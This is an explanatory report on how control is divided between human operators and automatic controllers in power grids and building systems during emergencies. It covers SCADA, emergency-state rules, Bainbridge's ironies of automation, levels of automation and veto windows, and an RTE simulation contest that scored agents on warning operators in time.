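# Keeping human operators in control of automated power grids and buildings during emergencies

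## How grids and buildings are controlled, and where people can intervene

Electric power grids and large buildings are cyber-physical systems, in which networked computers monitor and control physical equipment such as transmission lines or chillers. Automatic controllers make most of the adjustments, while an operator on duty supervises them and has authority to intervene. The division of work between controller and operator becomes critical in an emergency, because some dangers develop faster than a person can react, while others build up over minutes or hours and require judgement about circumstances that the controller's designers did not foresee. Engineers and managers therefore have to decide beforehand which actions the controller may take alone, which need a person's approval, and how that person will get enough information in time to approve or refuse.

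The basic unit of control in both grids and buildings is the control loop. NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), a manual from the US standards agency, divides the loop into a sensor, a controller and an actuator. The sensor takes a measurement, the controller compares it with a target value (the set point) and calculates a correction, and the actuator, such as a valve, breaker or motor, carries out the correction. One loop can supply the set point for another, and cycle times run from milliseconds to minutes. Operators monitor and adjust these loops through a human-machine interface, in practice a bank of screens that displays measurements and accepts new set points or direct commands.

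### From a power line to the control room and back

An instrument transformer at a substation scales down the current on a high-voltage line to a level that electronics can measure. A remote terminal unit, a small computer wired to the substation's equipment, sends the reading to the control centre. A server there polls these units at fixed intervals (5 or 60 seconds in NIST's example) and watches for urgent alarms between polls. *Reliability Standard BAL-005-1*, from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), allows at most six seconds between scans of the data that operators need to balance supply and demand. Engineers call the whole telemetry and command network SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition).

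Raw readings are incomplete and sometimes contradictory, so they go next to the energy management system, a suite of programs that NERC's *Analysis and Risk Mitigations for Loss of EMS Functions (2018–2020)* (2021) describes. A state estimator fits the readings to a model of the network and calculates the voltage at every node. Contingency analysis uses that result to simulate what would happen if a given line or generator failed. Automatic generation control adjusts the output of many power plants to keep supply and demand in balance. The operator's screen therefore shows both measured and calculated values.

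Commands follow the same path in reverse. An operator who sees the line approaching its limit might open a breaker elsewhere so that power takes another route. The command goes from the operator's screen to the SCADA server, then to the remote terminal unit, then to the breaker, and a later reading shows the breaker's new position. *SCADA Systems*, a lecture from the Swedish technical university KTH, lists what such commands can adjust: switches, the tap changers that alter a transformer's voltage ratio, capacitors and reactors, and the set points of generators. It also calls the human-machine interface a weak link, because operators can misread it or be overwhelmed by it.

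Grid companies reported 220 partial or complete failures of energy management systems to NERC in 2018–2020. The median failure lasted about an hour, and nearly half involved the state estimator or contingency analysis. None led to a loss of generation, lines or customer load. This is reassuring for times when little else is going wrong, but it is weaker evidence about failures that coincide with a storm.

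### The N-1 rule and the grid's emergency state

Operators spend much of their time preparing for possible failures. The N-1 rule requires the grid to survive the loss of any one element. Under the European Union's 2017 rules for operating transmission grids, the elements that remain in service must accommodate the new situation without violating operational limits. Suppose two parallel lines can each carry 1,000 megawatts indefinitely, and each is carrying 600. If one trips, the other must carry 1,200, so on those figures alone the pair fails the test.

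Lines can tolerate a moderate overload for a while before they overheat, and the rule allows for this. If the surviving line can carry 1,200 megawatts for twenty minutes, the grid company may count the situation as secure, provided it has a remedial action ready that takes less than twenty minutes. (A remedial action is any step that relieves a grid problem, such as switching a line or changing a plant's output.) The operator has those twenty minutes to act. The European Union's rules require a fresh contingency analysis at least every fifteen minutes, so that the list of dangerous failures stays roughly up to date.

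The same rules give "emergency" a legal meaning. A grid is in the alert state when all its flows and voltages are within limits but some listed failure would break them even after remedial action. It enters the emergency state when any one of these conditions holds:

- a flow, voltage or other quantity has crossed an operational limit;
- frequency has left the bounds set for the normal and alert states;
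- the grid company has activated a measure from its defence plan, the set of steps it keeps for stopping a disturbance from spreading;
- essential monitoring, switching, communication or analysis tools have been out of service for more than 30 minutes.

Under the last condition, a control room that has lost its state estimator for an hour is in an emergency even if every customer still has power. Blackout is a separate state, which begins when the company's area loses more than half its demand or has no voltage for three minutes.

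### From a thermostat to the building manager's screen

A building automation system works in the same way over shorter distances. In NIST's example of an office, sensors send temperature and humidity to a building controller, which compares them with the set points and signals a variable air volume box, a motorised damper in the duct, to let more or less air through. The same system may also run boilers, chillers, lighting, door locks and fire equipment, and it alerts staff when a device fails. From a workstation, the operator, often a facilities manager with other duties, can change a set point or schedule, or command a fan directly, and the command goes back through the controller to the motor.

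How long that person has to respond depends on how fast the room warms once cooling stops, which can be roughly calculated. If people, lights and machines in an office give off 30 watts per square metre under a three-metre ceiling, the air alone would warm by about half a degree a minute. Furniture and wall surfaces also absorb heat. If they store five to ten times as much as the air, the room warms by one degree every ten to twenty minutes. On the same assumptions, a server room that gives off 1,000 watts per square metre warms some thirty times faster, by a degree in well under a minute, so some rooms in a building leave much less time to respond than an office does.

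Fire functions act faster. In a common arrangement, a smoke detector signals a fire alarm panel, which automatically sounds the alarm and stops fans or closes dampers so that the ducts do not spread smoke. Firefighters or trained staff can then take over the fans from a separate panel, for instance to clear smoke from a stairwell.

"Emergency" has a looser meaning for buildings than for grids. In a building, it covers fire and smoke, a failure of cooling or ventilation that endangers people or equipment, a loss of power, and tampering that leaves staff unable to trust their readings or commands. An uncomfortable meeting room is not an emergency, though it may trigger the same kind of alarm.

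### Which time scales leave room for a person

| Process | Typical time | What acts first | Room for a person during the event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protection relays | Milliseconds | A relay at the substation | None |
| Automatic load shedding | Seconds | Relays that measure frequency | None |
| Frequency and voltage control | Seconds to minutes | Generator governors, automatic generation control, tap changers | Little at first, more after the first minutes |
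| Remedial action by an operator | Minutes, or hours if a plant must start | The operator | Yes, if the warning comes early enough |
| Building temperature | Tens of minutes, less in server rooms | The building controller | Usually |

A protection relay detects short circuits and trips a breaker to isolate them. According to the trade site Energy Central, this takes microseconds to milliseconds, far less time than a person needs to react. Relays usually store their own programming so that they can act without the control centre.

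Load shedding, the deliberate disconnection of customers to save the rest of the grid, is nearly as fast. Frequency, nominally 50 hertz in Europe, drops when demand exceeds generation, and the initial rate of fall is approximately

$$\frac{f_0 \, \Delta P}{2H}$$

where $f_0$ is the nominal frequency, $\Delta P$ the missing power as a share of the capacity of the running generators, and $H$ the number of seconds for which their stored spinning energy could supply full output. With a tenth of the power missing and $H$ at 5 seconds, frequency falls by half a hertz per second and would reach 49 hertz in two seconds if nothing else responded. At that level, under the emergency and restoration code of the European Union (2017), relays in continental Europe start to cut off 5 percent of demand. They continue in at least six steps, to 45 percent at 48 hertz, and the code tells grid companies to avoid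 any intentional delay. People control this layer beforehand, by choosing thresholds and deciding which districts go first. The companies must review their defence plans at least every five years.

Smaller imbalances leave more time. Governors on the generators respond at once to the frequency they measure locally. NERC's *Frequency Response Standard Background Document* (2012) calls this primary control. In continental Europe these first reserves must be fully active within 30 seconds, and in Great Britain within 10. Secondary control then returns frequency to its target through manual or automated dispatch from a central system. This is the first layer in which a person has a regular role. The NERC definition reproduced in PS-Wiki's *Secondary Control* (2025) includes the dispatcher's own adjustments and gives a time range of "minutes". The European Union sets fifteen minutes as the time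 to restore frequency after any imbalance up to the largest the grid is designed for. After larger disturbances, automatic generation control or operator action often takes tens of minutes, according to the National Academies' *Terrorism and the Electric Power Delivery System* (2012).

Voltage problems can move back and forth between these layers. Basler, a maker of relays and generator controls, describes a hypothetical case in which tap changers act one minute after a disturbance, which raises the voltage at customers' premises and therefore the load. The operators have several minutes, enough time to act, but they accept a heavily loaded line because they do not know that nearby generators have reached their limits. A relay then trips the line, part of the grid separates without enough generation, and only load shedding can still prevent collapse.

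Operators' work in such minutes is still largely manual. *Towards an AI Assistant for Power Grid Operators* (Marot, Rozier and colleagues, 2020), written at RTE, the French transmission company, describes how operators there explore possible remedies by hand, relying mostly on experience, and check their choice in a simulator before they act. Switching a line is quick, but starting a power plant can take a few hours, so operators may have to order the best remedy for an evening overload around midday.

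### In, on and out of the loop

Three phrases describe a person's role relative to a controller. Each applies to a single action, so the same operator can be in the loop for one action and on the loop for another.

A person is *in the loop* when an action happens only after that person chooses or approves it. On a grid, software may propose opening a breaker, but the breaker stays closed until the operator sends the command. In NIST's building example, a sensor detects high temperature in a server room, and control-centre staff then switch on an auxiliary air conditioner.

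A person is *on the loop* when the controller acts by itself while the person watches and can stop or change the action. For example, automatic generation control continually adjusts power plants, and a dispatcher can suspend it or correct its output. Similarly, an office ventilation system moves its own dampers while a facilities manager watches and can override it, which means canceling or replacing an action the controller has chosen.

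A person is *out of the loop* when they still nominally supervise a system but no longer follow it well enough to step in. A grid operator who has accepted a tool's recommendations for a year may be unable to find a remedy on the day the tool stops. A facilities manager who has long left the chillers to an optimising program may not know why a valve is closed when a heat alarm sounds. Marot and colleagues link this effect to the loss of skill and warn that persuasive recommendations could cause it. The term does not apply to protection relays, which are designed to trip without anyone supervising each trip.

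### What a controller can do for the operator

The first service is a *warning*. To be useful, it must stand out and come while a remedy is still available. Standing out has become harder, and a controller that warned of everything would make the problem worse. Marot, Kelly and colleagues (2022) report in *Perspectives on Future Power System Control Centers for Energy Transition* that upgrades to protection and control equipment have typically brought a vast increase in the alarms and data points sent to control rooms, swamping operators with superfluous information.

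A controller can also *pass on information about an intrusion*. The incidents that NIST lists for industrial systems include blocked data, altered alarm thresholds, and false information sent to operators, either to hide an unauthorised change or to provoke a harmful response. For example, an attacker who makes a normal line look overloaded may trick the operator into causing damage. An intrusion detection system, which is software that looks for signs of unauthorised access or tampering, can flag a possible attack, but its alerts have often gone to security staff. The grid or building operator needs more practical information about which readings to distrust and which commands may not arrive.

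Finally, the operator and the controller can *share the decision*. The controller may propose an action and wait for approval. It may announce an action and carry it out unless the operator objects within a set time, called a veto window. Or it may act at once and let the operator reverse the action afterwards. Researchers grade these arrangements by level of automation. Either side can also request a takeover, in which control passes entirely from one to the other. Marot and colleagues (2022) would keep the operator's confirmation for non-trivial decisions, but accept that designers might drop it where a fast response is needed, "possibly during some emergencies". They also expect confirmation to improve the operator's situation awareness, meaning knowledge of what the system is doing, why, and what it is likely to do next. If that is right, dropping confirmation for speed leaves the operator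 with less of this knowledge later in the same emergency, when the controller reaches its limits and hands the grid back.

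## Theory: who should decide when time is short

The obvious arrangement, in which a controller runs the process and an operator steps in when it fails, has a flaw. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) drew on studies of process plants and flight decks to argue that automating a process can enlarge the problems of its human operators. She uses "irony" to mean a result directly opposite to the one people expected. Her opening example of a highly automated system that still needs people is the electric power network.

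### Bainbridge's argument, step by step

Designers often automate because they consider operators slow and unreliable. They automate the tasks they can specify and leave the rest to the operator, who ends up with an arbitrary collection of jobs and little support for doing them. Designers' own mistakes can also be a major source of operating problems.

One job still left to operators is taking over from the automatic controller, which requires skill. Experienced operators can move a plant smoothly from one setting to another with few adjustments, while novices overshoot and make the output swing back and forth. This skill fades without use, so an experienced operator who has spent years watching a controller may perform like a novice. Operators also tend to take over when something has already gone wrong, which requires more skill than usual.

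Operators' knowledge also fades. They learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the results, and classroom teaching without practice is a poor substitute. Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of the time relied on the skills of former manual operators, and that their successors would never acquire those skills. Operators also need a current picture of the process, built from their own recent predictions and decisions. In manually run plants, some operators came to the control room fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to form this picture. The overloaded line described earlier can carry its excess for twenty minutes, and an operator without a current picture could spend most of that time forming one.

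The other job left to operators is monitoring. Laboratory vigilance studies had found that even highly motivated people can concentrate for only about half an hour on a display where little happens. An alarm can alert operators to problems, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. More fundamentally, if engineers installed the computer because it can weigh more factors than a person, and faster, no person can check its decisions as it makes them. The operator can judge only whether the decisions look acceptable, which Bainbridge called "an impossible task".

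Bainbridge bases this argument on other people's experiments. She grants that operators who deal with frequent alarms get plenty of practice. The problem is worst where operators almost never have to step in, so the most successful automation may require the most spending on training.

The remedies depend on the time available. For failures that develop within seconds and without warning, Bainbridge wanted a reliable automatic response. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they should not build the process. For somewhat slower failures, operators can "buy time" with responses they have practised on a simulator until they are automatic. With several minutes, a person can work out what is happening and shut the process down. Where shutdown is cheap and simple, the automatic controller can do it alone. That may suit a single chiller,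 but operators cannot shut down a power grid while they diagnose a problem, so they have to stabilise it while it runs.

Bainbridge also suggested giving operators a short period of manual control in every shift. At one automated plant, the night staff switched the process to manual unless managers were present. Controllers should also make their failures obvious. A controller that keeps correcting for a developing fault can hide it until it is beyond control, so the controller should report unusual corrections as well as exceeded limits. Basler's hypothetical blackout shows why this matters on a grid, because the operators in it do not know that nearby generators have reached their limits.

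Forty years later, Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of ‘human factors’*, extended the idea from automation to training, procedures and design, which can also worsen the problems they are meant to solve. Bainbridge had already noticed this in training, where companies teach operators to follow instructions and then rely on those operators to supply the intelligence that the instructions lack.

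### Ten levels and four stages on one overloaded line

Control can shift between operators and automation by degrees. In 1978, Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank described ten levels of control, ranging from manual to automatic. Inagaki's *Adaptive Automation* (2003) reproduces a simplified version of their scale. The table below applies that version to the overloaded line, where possible remedies include opening a breaker elsewhere and lowering a power plant's output.

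| Level | What the software does about the overload |
|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing; the operator finds a remedy and carries it out |
| 2 | Lists every available remedy |
| 3 | Narrows the list to a few |
| 4 | Recommends one |
| 5 | Carries out its recommendation if the operator approves |
| 6 | Carries it out unless the operator vetoes it within a set time |
| 7 | Carries it out, then informs the operator |
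| 8 | Carries it out and informs the operator only on request |
| 9 | Carries it out and informs the operator only if the software rates it worth reporting |
| 10 | Carries it out and ignores the operator |

Up to level 5, the operator is in the loop and makes the final decision. At level 6, the operator is on the loop, and Inagaki sees this level as breaking the principle that a human must always hold final authority. At level 7, the operator can still reverse the action, but only after it has had some effect.

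A single number hides a good deal, however, because software may do one part of a task and leave another to a person. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, offered a framework for deciding which functions to automate and how far, on the view that automation changes people's work as well as replacing some of it. They separated four stages, each with its own level:

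- *Information acquisition*: meters and remote terminal units report 1,200 megawatts on a line rated for 1,000.
- *Information analysis*: the energy management system calculates that the line will overheat in twenty minutes.
- *Decision selection*: somebody or something chooses between the breaker and the power plant.
- *Action implementation*: a command goes out and the equipment moves.

Today's control rooms typically automate the first two stages heavily and leave the choice to the operator. Inagaki recounts that a committee of the US National Research Council recommended a similar division for air traffic control. It said that computers should gather and analyse information and controllers should make the decisions, with an exception for some aids then in development.

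The stages affect one another, though. Aircraft software delays the fire bell during take-off until the aircraft reaches a set height, such as 400 feet, to avoid distracting the pilots at a critical moment. The pilots still decide how to respond to a fire, but the designer has chosen when they hear the warning. Suppressing minor alarms in a control room during a storm means making the same kind of choice for the operators.

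Software can also complete an action that a person has chosen. Before an airliner crashed near Cali, Colombia, in 1995, the pilots responded at once to a ground-proximity alert and climbed at full power, but left the speed brake extended. Inagaki suggests that software could have retracted the brake once the pilots had chosen to climb, since hardly anyone would want full thrust and the brake together.

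### Approval, veto windows and silence

*Approval before action* guards against the controller's mistakes as long as the operator has the time and knowledge to spot them. It works badly when the operator is overloaded. Inagaki quotes the engineer William Rouse's explanation that people who need an aid most have the least attention to spare for managing it. Approval can also become a formality if the operator cannot follow the calculation. Bainbridge proposed making the computer decide by methods and at a pace that a person can follow, even where a different method would be technically better.

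A *veto window* reverses the meaning of silence. If $w$ is the length of the window, it has to satisfy

$$t_{\text{operator}} \le w \le T - t_{\text{remedy}}$$

where $t_{\text{operator}}$ is the time the operator needs to notice, understand and answer, $T$ is the time left when the controller announces its remedy, and $t_{\text{remedy}}$ is the time the remedy takes to work. Suppose the software spends five of the line's twenty minutes finding a remedy that takes three minutes to work. The window can then last at most twelve minutes. If the operator has lost track of the grid and needs fifteen minutes to form a picture of it, no window is long enough, and the right to object exists only on paper.

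The best level also depends on what designers want to optimise. Furukawa, Niwa and Inagaki simulated a nuclear plant's procedure for a ruptured steam generator tube at levels 5, 6 and 7. Level 6, which gives the operator time to veto an action, had the shortest expected completion time. Level 7, which acts first and informs the operator afterwards, imposed the least mental load. The operators were also simulated, with assumed reliabilities, so the study is better evidence that the two aims conflict than of how real crews would perform.

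Designers then have to choose a *default*, which is what the system does if nobody answers. Inagaki describes a system for combat aircraft that warns the pilot to pull up when it predicts a collision with the ground. If the pilot pulls up hard, the computer does not intervene, but if the pilot does not respond, it flies the manoeuvre itself. Acting without a response makes sense here because hitting the ground is far worse than an unnecessary climb.

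The same comparison gives different defaults in different situations. For the overloaded line, a modest cut in a plant's output is a better default than disconnecting customers because it is easy to reverse. If nobody answers, the building controller might start the standby cooling for a server room that is heating up, but for a warm office it could leave the equipment alone and call a second member of staff.

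### Warning, acting and taking control back

Inagaki and Sheridan (2012), in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, put the choice between warning and acting into probabilities. In their example the car ahead brakes sharply and the driver behind does nothing. Let $d$ be the probability that the computer recognises the danger, $n$ the probability that it recognises the driver's inaction, and $r$ the probability that the driver responds effectively to a warning. If the computer's two judgements fail independently, the probabilities of preventing the accident are

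$$P_{\text{warn}} = d\,n\,r \qquad P_{\text{act}} = d\,n$$

With illustrative values of 0.95, 0.99 and 0.7, a warning prevents about 66 percent of such accidents and automatic braking prevents about 94 percent. Automatic braking can never do worse than a warning on this measure, because it does not depend on the driver's response.

A computer will mistake a safe road for a dangerous one equally often whether it is designed to warn the driver or to brake automatically. But a needless warning only annoys the driver and erodes trust, while needless braking may cause a rear-end collision. Waiting for more data would reduce false alarms but leave a person less time to respond to a warning. Dangerous overloads are rare on a grid, so even a small false-alarm rate could produce more needless interventions than useful ones. Under the formulas, automatic action is therefore better only when it prevents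 more harm than it causes in safe situations.

The next choice is *who may take control back*. Inagaki and Sheridan compare two ways of stopping a driver from changing lanes into the path of a faster car. Under hard protection, the computer temporarily ignores the steering wheel. Under soft protection, the wheel becomes stiffer, but a driver who pushes harder can still turn it. Hard protection prevents more accidents when the computer is right, but the driver can't override it when the computer is wrong.

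In simulator experiments, drivers readily accepted automatic braking when they had failed to brake. They did not fully accept a computer that blocked a lane change they wanted to make, even though it never made an error. Grid operators might similarly welcome a controller that relieves an overload they have missed, but resent one that blocks their breaker command.

It must also be clear to operators whether they have taken back control. In 1994 an airliner crashed at Nagoya, Japan, after the pilot unintentionally set the autopilot to abandon the landing and climb. The pilot knew which mode the autopilot was in but did not follow the correct procedure to cancel it, and kept pushing the aircraft down while the autopilot pushed it up. A similar but far less dangerous conflict occurs when a facilities manager opens a damper and the building controller closes it on its next cycle. An override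 should stop the controller from countering the operator's command, and the screen should show that it has.

### A worked example of expected cost

Whether a person or a controller should decide depends partly on quantities that change during an emergency. The following figures are purely illustrative. The controller chooses wrongly with probability 0.05, and a wrong choice costs 10 units, so its expected cost is 0.05 × 10 = 0.5. The person misses the deadline with probability $q$, which costs 20, and otherwise chooses wrongly with probability 0.02. The person's expected cost is

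$$20q + (1-q) \times 0.02 \times 10$$

A third arrangement combines the two. If there is time, the person decides, but the controller acts if the person has not considered the matter before the deadline.

| Arrangement | Cost at q = 0.3 | Cost at q = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| The controller decides | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| The person decides, and silence means no action | 6.14 | 0.40 |
| The person decides, and the controller acts on silence | 0.29 | 0.20 |

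If either the controller or the person must decide alone, the person is the better choice only when $q$, the chance that they miss the deadline, is below about 0.015, or one in sixty-six. The threshold is this low because a missed deadline is twice as bad as a wrong action. At $q = 0.3$, waiting for the person makes sense only if the controller would be wrong more than 61 percent of the time.

The combined arrangement, in effect a veto window, has the lowest cost in both columns, partly because the calculation assumes that waiting adds no cost and that the operator's judgement is independent of the controller's. If the operator accepts every proposal, the cost returns to 0.50. Shared errors have a similar but milder effect. If false readings mislead both the controller and the operator in 4% of cases, the operator's error probability is at least 0.04, and the combined cost at $q = 0.3$ rises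 from 0.29 to at least 0.43. An intruder who tampers with measurements would try to mislead both in this way.

The table also leaves out *lost practice*, because it treats $q$ as a fixed property of the person. If Bainbridge is right, $q$ depends on how often the person has made such decisions before. A company that hands every decision to the controller because $q$ is slightly too high today may find that $q$ is much higher in five years, when the controller meets a situation it cannot handle. Making the best choice in each separate emergency could therefore lead to worse results over the life of the system.

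The figures also leave out accountability. In *Human-controllable AI*, Liu and Xu (2025) argue that if people give up control completely, responsibility becomes unclear and public trust suffers. They would let software decide routine matters alone, require human supervision at moderate risk, and reserve high-risk decisions for people. This ranking is hard to apply to a grid, where disconnecting a district is serious but may have to happen within seconds. Inagaki and Sheridan warn against blaming an operator who had formal authority but almost no time to use it. Apart from any legal duty of oversight, it seems fairer to hold the people who set the thresholds beforehand responsible for such actions.

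### Authority that shifts with conditions

If the best decision-maker changes, a fixed division of work will sometimes be wrong. Inagaki's alternative is adaptive automation, in which functions move between person and machine according to stated criteria. The two can *share* control by working on a function at the same time. The machine may extend the person's abilities, as power steering does, or reduce their effort, as a lane-keeping system does. They may also split the function, with the driver steering while the car controls its speed. When they *trade* control, one performs the whole function for a while, then hands it over. Trading is harder to engineer because the machine must be able to do the entire job. A grid company might have an automatic controller hold voltages steady while the operator deals with an overload (sharing), or let it handle the overload from start to finish (trading).

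An event, such as the loss of a power line, can trigger a shift of control between the operator and the automation. Such an event is easy to detect but is a poor guide to the operator's state, since it may overwhelm one person and barely trouble another. Engineers can instead measure the operator's workload through performance, heart rate or pupil size. These measurements track the individual more closely, but they fluctuate, some people dislike constant monitoring, and a drop in performance shows up only after the operator needed help. A model of the operator might predict trouble earlier, if engineers could build one that was accurate enough.

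Whether the person or the computer should decide when to use automation is also an open question. In one laboratory study that Inagaki cites, people managed resources better when they made this decision themselves. In other studies, computers were better at switching the automation on when workload changed abruptly, and tired participants were less likely to use it when they should have.

Inagaki's most exact analysis concerns an engine alarm during take-off. Pilots normally abort below a critical speed, V1, and continue above it because they may not have enough runway left to stop. They have one or two seconds to notice the alarm, understand it, decide and begin to brake. In the model, the alarm may be false, the pilot may misread it or hesitate, and the harm from a wrong or late decision varies with the situation. Inagaki compared the expected losses after an alarm and proved that neither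 the pilot nor the computer should always decide. The pilot should decide when the aircraft is far below V1, and the computer should decide when the aircraft is almost at V1 and the pilot may hesitate. In between, who should decide depends on the circumstances.

The display causes part of the pilot's difficulty. An "Engine failure" message calls for stopping if it appears before V1 and going if it appears after, so the pilot has to work out which action to take under extreme time pressure. Inagaki showed that leaving the pilot in authority throughout would require a display that shows the instruction itself, "Go" or "Abort". In later experiments, Inagaki, Takae and Moray found that improving the display alone did not make decisions as accurate as shifting authority did.

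The overloaded line presents the same problem over a longer time. An operator with eighteen minutes left can compare remedies and overrule the software with little risk, but if two minutes remain and the operator hasn't answered, waiting longer mainly raises the chance that a relay will trip the line. A company could therefore begin at level 5 and announce when authority will move to level 6 or 7. It would have to set that time from its own estimates of error and delay, because the take-off proof does not supply it.

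Shifting authority between operator and controller creates its own problems. In one experiment, a tracking task alternated between manual and automatic control every 15, 30 or 60 seconds, and very short cycles disrupted performance. A margin between the conditions for handing over and handing back would prevent such rapid switching. For example, the controller might take over when five minutes remain and return control only after the line has stayed within its limits for ten minutes. Elaborate rules also produce what researchers call automation surprises. If an operator believes that one condition holds when a slightly different one has triggered the switch, they will not understand what the controller does next. Bainbridge likewise stressed that people must know which tasks the computer is handling, and how.

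### A fuzzy system for electricity distribution

Researchers in Iran have tried to automate the choice of automation level, an approach they call adaptive autonomy. In *AAFGDES*, Fereidunian, Akhoundi and Lesani worked with the Greater Tehran Electrical Distribution Company on a fuzzy expert system that selects a level of automation for the company's network. They used six scenarios to compare ways of training the system. Khosravi and Fereidunian (2019) applied the approach to grid cybersecurity in *Enhancing Smart Grid Cyber-Security Using A Fuzzy Adaptive Autonomy Expert System*.

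The inputs are "performance shaping factors", conditions that affect how well people and automation work together. In a fuzzy system, a condition can be partly true. Suppose the rule "if workload is high, use level 7" applies with a weight of 0.8, and the rule "if the situation is unfamiliar, use level 4" with a weight of 0.2. A simple weighted average gives 0.8 × 7 + 0.2 × 4 = 6.4, which rounds to level 6. Gradient descent trains the system by adjusting its numbers in small steps, each of which reduces the gap between its output and the levels experts chose for known cases.

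Khosravi and Fereidunian took their cases from the judgements of senior experts and gave more important factors more weight. Because they had little data, they tested the system by leaving out one case at a time, training on the rest and predicting the missing one. They report that it found proper levels, meaning levels in line with expert judgement, in nine scenarios, including new conditions. The test does not show that operators would catch more errors, or that fewer customers would lose power, if a company used those levels.

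Averaging also treats the levels as evenly spaced, but the step from 6 to 7 removes the operator's chance to stop an action before it happens, while the step from 2 to 3 only shortens a list of options. An output of 6.4 also does not specify how much time the operator will have to object.

### Do levels help designers?

*Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* treats the problem with levels of automation as more fundamental. Jamieson and Skraaning, two researchers with long experience of nuclear control-room simulators, wrote it in reply to a position paper by David Kaber, a human-factors professor. Kaber had defended the framework while conceding that experiments on it gave inconsistent results. He argued that levels are handy, that researchers have nothing better to offer designers, and that nobody should discard them without a replacement. He proposed more realistic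 research and a finer classification instead. He also pointed out that SAE, an engineering standards body, had recently adopted a six-level taxonomy of driving automation.

Jamieson and Skraaning reply that a model with poor predictive power is not useful, and that finer categories will not fix a faulty concept. A meta-analysis that supports the framework pooled 18 studies, only four of which used participants other than students. In the few studies of complex work, including their own with licensed nuclear operators, Jamieson and Skraaning found little sign that the degree of automation had the predicted effects. They accept that levels of automation may predict performance in simple laboratory tasks, but doubt that such results apply to a control room.

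Some practitioners have also found levels of automation unhelpful. Several airlines wrote policies around a fixed ranking of levels, then dropped it because pilots combine the autopilot, automatic throttle and other functions in ways that don't fit a single order. At a 2014 workshop on automated oil drilling, a software architect whose technical group had discussed levels over five or six meetings asked whether anyone present found them useful, and nobody did. These are anecdotes from two industries, but the airlines' complaint also applies to a grid, where relays, voltage controllers and dispatch software act at the same time and under different rules.

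The objection is stronger against using levels for prediction than against using them as vocabulary. An engineer who is told that a remedial action runs at level 6 knows that it will proceed unless the operator vetoes it, but not how long the veto window lasts, what the operator sees during it, or whether a later override will hold. Jamieson and Skraaning raise two further questions from their work on highly automated nuclear plants, and they found no useful guidance on either in the research on levels. They ask whether operators should deal with many separate automatic agents or with one that represents them all, and whether one crew member should conduct that dialogue or it should take place in the open. A control room that adopts a veto window has to settle the second question before the first alarm, or two operators may each assume that the other is deciding whether to veto.

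## Simulation contests: controllers that warn an operator in time

An operator can take over from a failing controller in time only if something signals the failure early. An ordinary overload alarm does this poorly, because a good controller relieves most overloads by itself. In 2021 RTE ran a programming contest in which the controller itself had to warn the operator, and lost points if the grid failed without a warning.

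The contest is part of the series "Learning to run a power network" (L2RPN), which began in 2019. Participants submit *agents*, programs that repeatedly read the state of a simulated grid and choose actions. Many train their agents by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and receives a numerical reward for good results. *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (Van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai, 2025) credits the series with speeding up research by giving everyone the same problem and benchmarks. But Marot (2022), an RTE researcher, argued in a presentation that nobody would deploy a purely autonomous agent and that operators would not trust one. RTE wanted an assistant that could communicate with operators and leave them in control.

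*Learning to run a power network with trust* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021), which describes the contest, gives two ways for an agent to signal low confidence. The agent can attach a confidence level to every action it proposes, or it can interrupt the operator when its confidence is low. The contest used the second method. The first leaves the monitoring to the operator, and Bainbridge considered monitoring a job ill suited to people. In their 2020 design for an operator's assistant, Marot and colleagues had argued that operators could not keep supervising everything on dozens of screens as grids became more complex.

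### The simulated grid and its opponent

The 2021 edition attracted 100 participants. According to L2RPN's *Competitions*, it opened in June and ended in September with three days of tests on scenarios the entrants had not seen. The grid was one third of a standard 118-node test network, and renewables supplied up to a fifth of its energy. Each of the 24 test scenarios lasted a week, or 2,016 five-minute steps.

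At each step, an agent could switch a line or rearrange the connections inside a substation, both of which were cheap, or change the output of power plants, which was expensive. It had more than 70,000 switching actions to choose from, but it could rearrange only one substation per step and had to wait, typically 15 minutes, before acting on the same equipment again. It could simulate an action on the current grid before taking it, much as operators do, but future demand and the next line to fail were unknown.

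About once a day, at random times, a second program called the opponent disconnected one of ten lines for two to eight hours, favouring heavily loaded lines. If another line then stayed overloaded for about 15 minutes, that line disconnected too, which could start a cascade. The scenario ended in failure as soon as any substation lost some of its demand, a far stricter criterion than the European Union's definition of a blackout.

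### A budget for the operator's attention

An alarm had to name one of three regions of the grid. If alarms had been free, an agent could have protected its score by sending one at every step. The organisers therefore gave each agent an attention budget, a modelled limit on how often it could call for the operator. With $a_t$ as the budget at step $t$ and 288 steps in a day, the rule is

$$a_{t+1} = \begin{cases} a_t - 1 & \text{if the agent sends an alarm} \\ \min\left(3,\; a_t + \dfrac{1.5}{288}\right) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

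Each alarm uses 1 point of an agent's budget, which refills by 1.5 points a day up to a maximum of 3. An agent needs a full point to send an alarm, so one with an empty budget must wait 1 ÷ 1.5 = 0.67 days, or 16 hours. An agent that used all 3 points in quick succession during a morning disturbance would be unable to warn anyone that evening. Grid2Op's *Observation*, part of the documentation for the contest's simulator, lists the remaining budget and the time since the last alarm among the data an agent can read, so an agent can learn to save its alarms.

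The formula is a crude model of a person. It deducts one point for every alarm, whether or not the warning is relevant and whether the operator is idle or already handling another problem. In the theory of trust behind the contest, however, a relevant warning strengthens the operator's relationship with the agent and an irrelevant one weakens it. Marot and colleagues also chose the contest's figures rather than deriving them from measurements of operators. How operators react to floods of alarms has to be studied in experiments with people.

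Only this formula represented the operator in the contest. Nobody received the alarms, and sending one changed nothing on the grid. The agent carried on alone until the week ended or the grid failed. The contest can therefore show how well agents warn, but not whether a person would notice the warning, believe it or find a remedy.

### How the contest scored an alarm

The organisers judged that an operator should ideally hear of a coming failure 35 minutes ahead, which leaves time to study the problem and make an informed choice. An alarm could count if it came between 10 and 60 minutes before the failure. They considered anything later too late to be useful, and anything earlier too unselective. The alarm score for each week was:

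- 100 points if the grid survived;
- up to 100 points if it failed after a valid alarm, depending on the timing, with a third deducted if the alarm named the wrong region;
- −200 points if it failed without a valid alarm.

If an agent had sent several valid alarms, only the best one counted.

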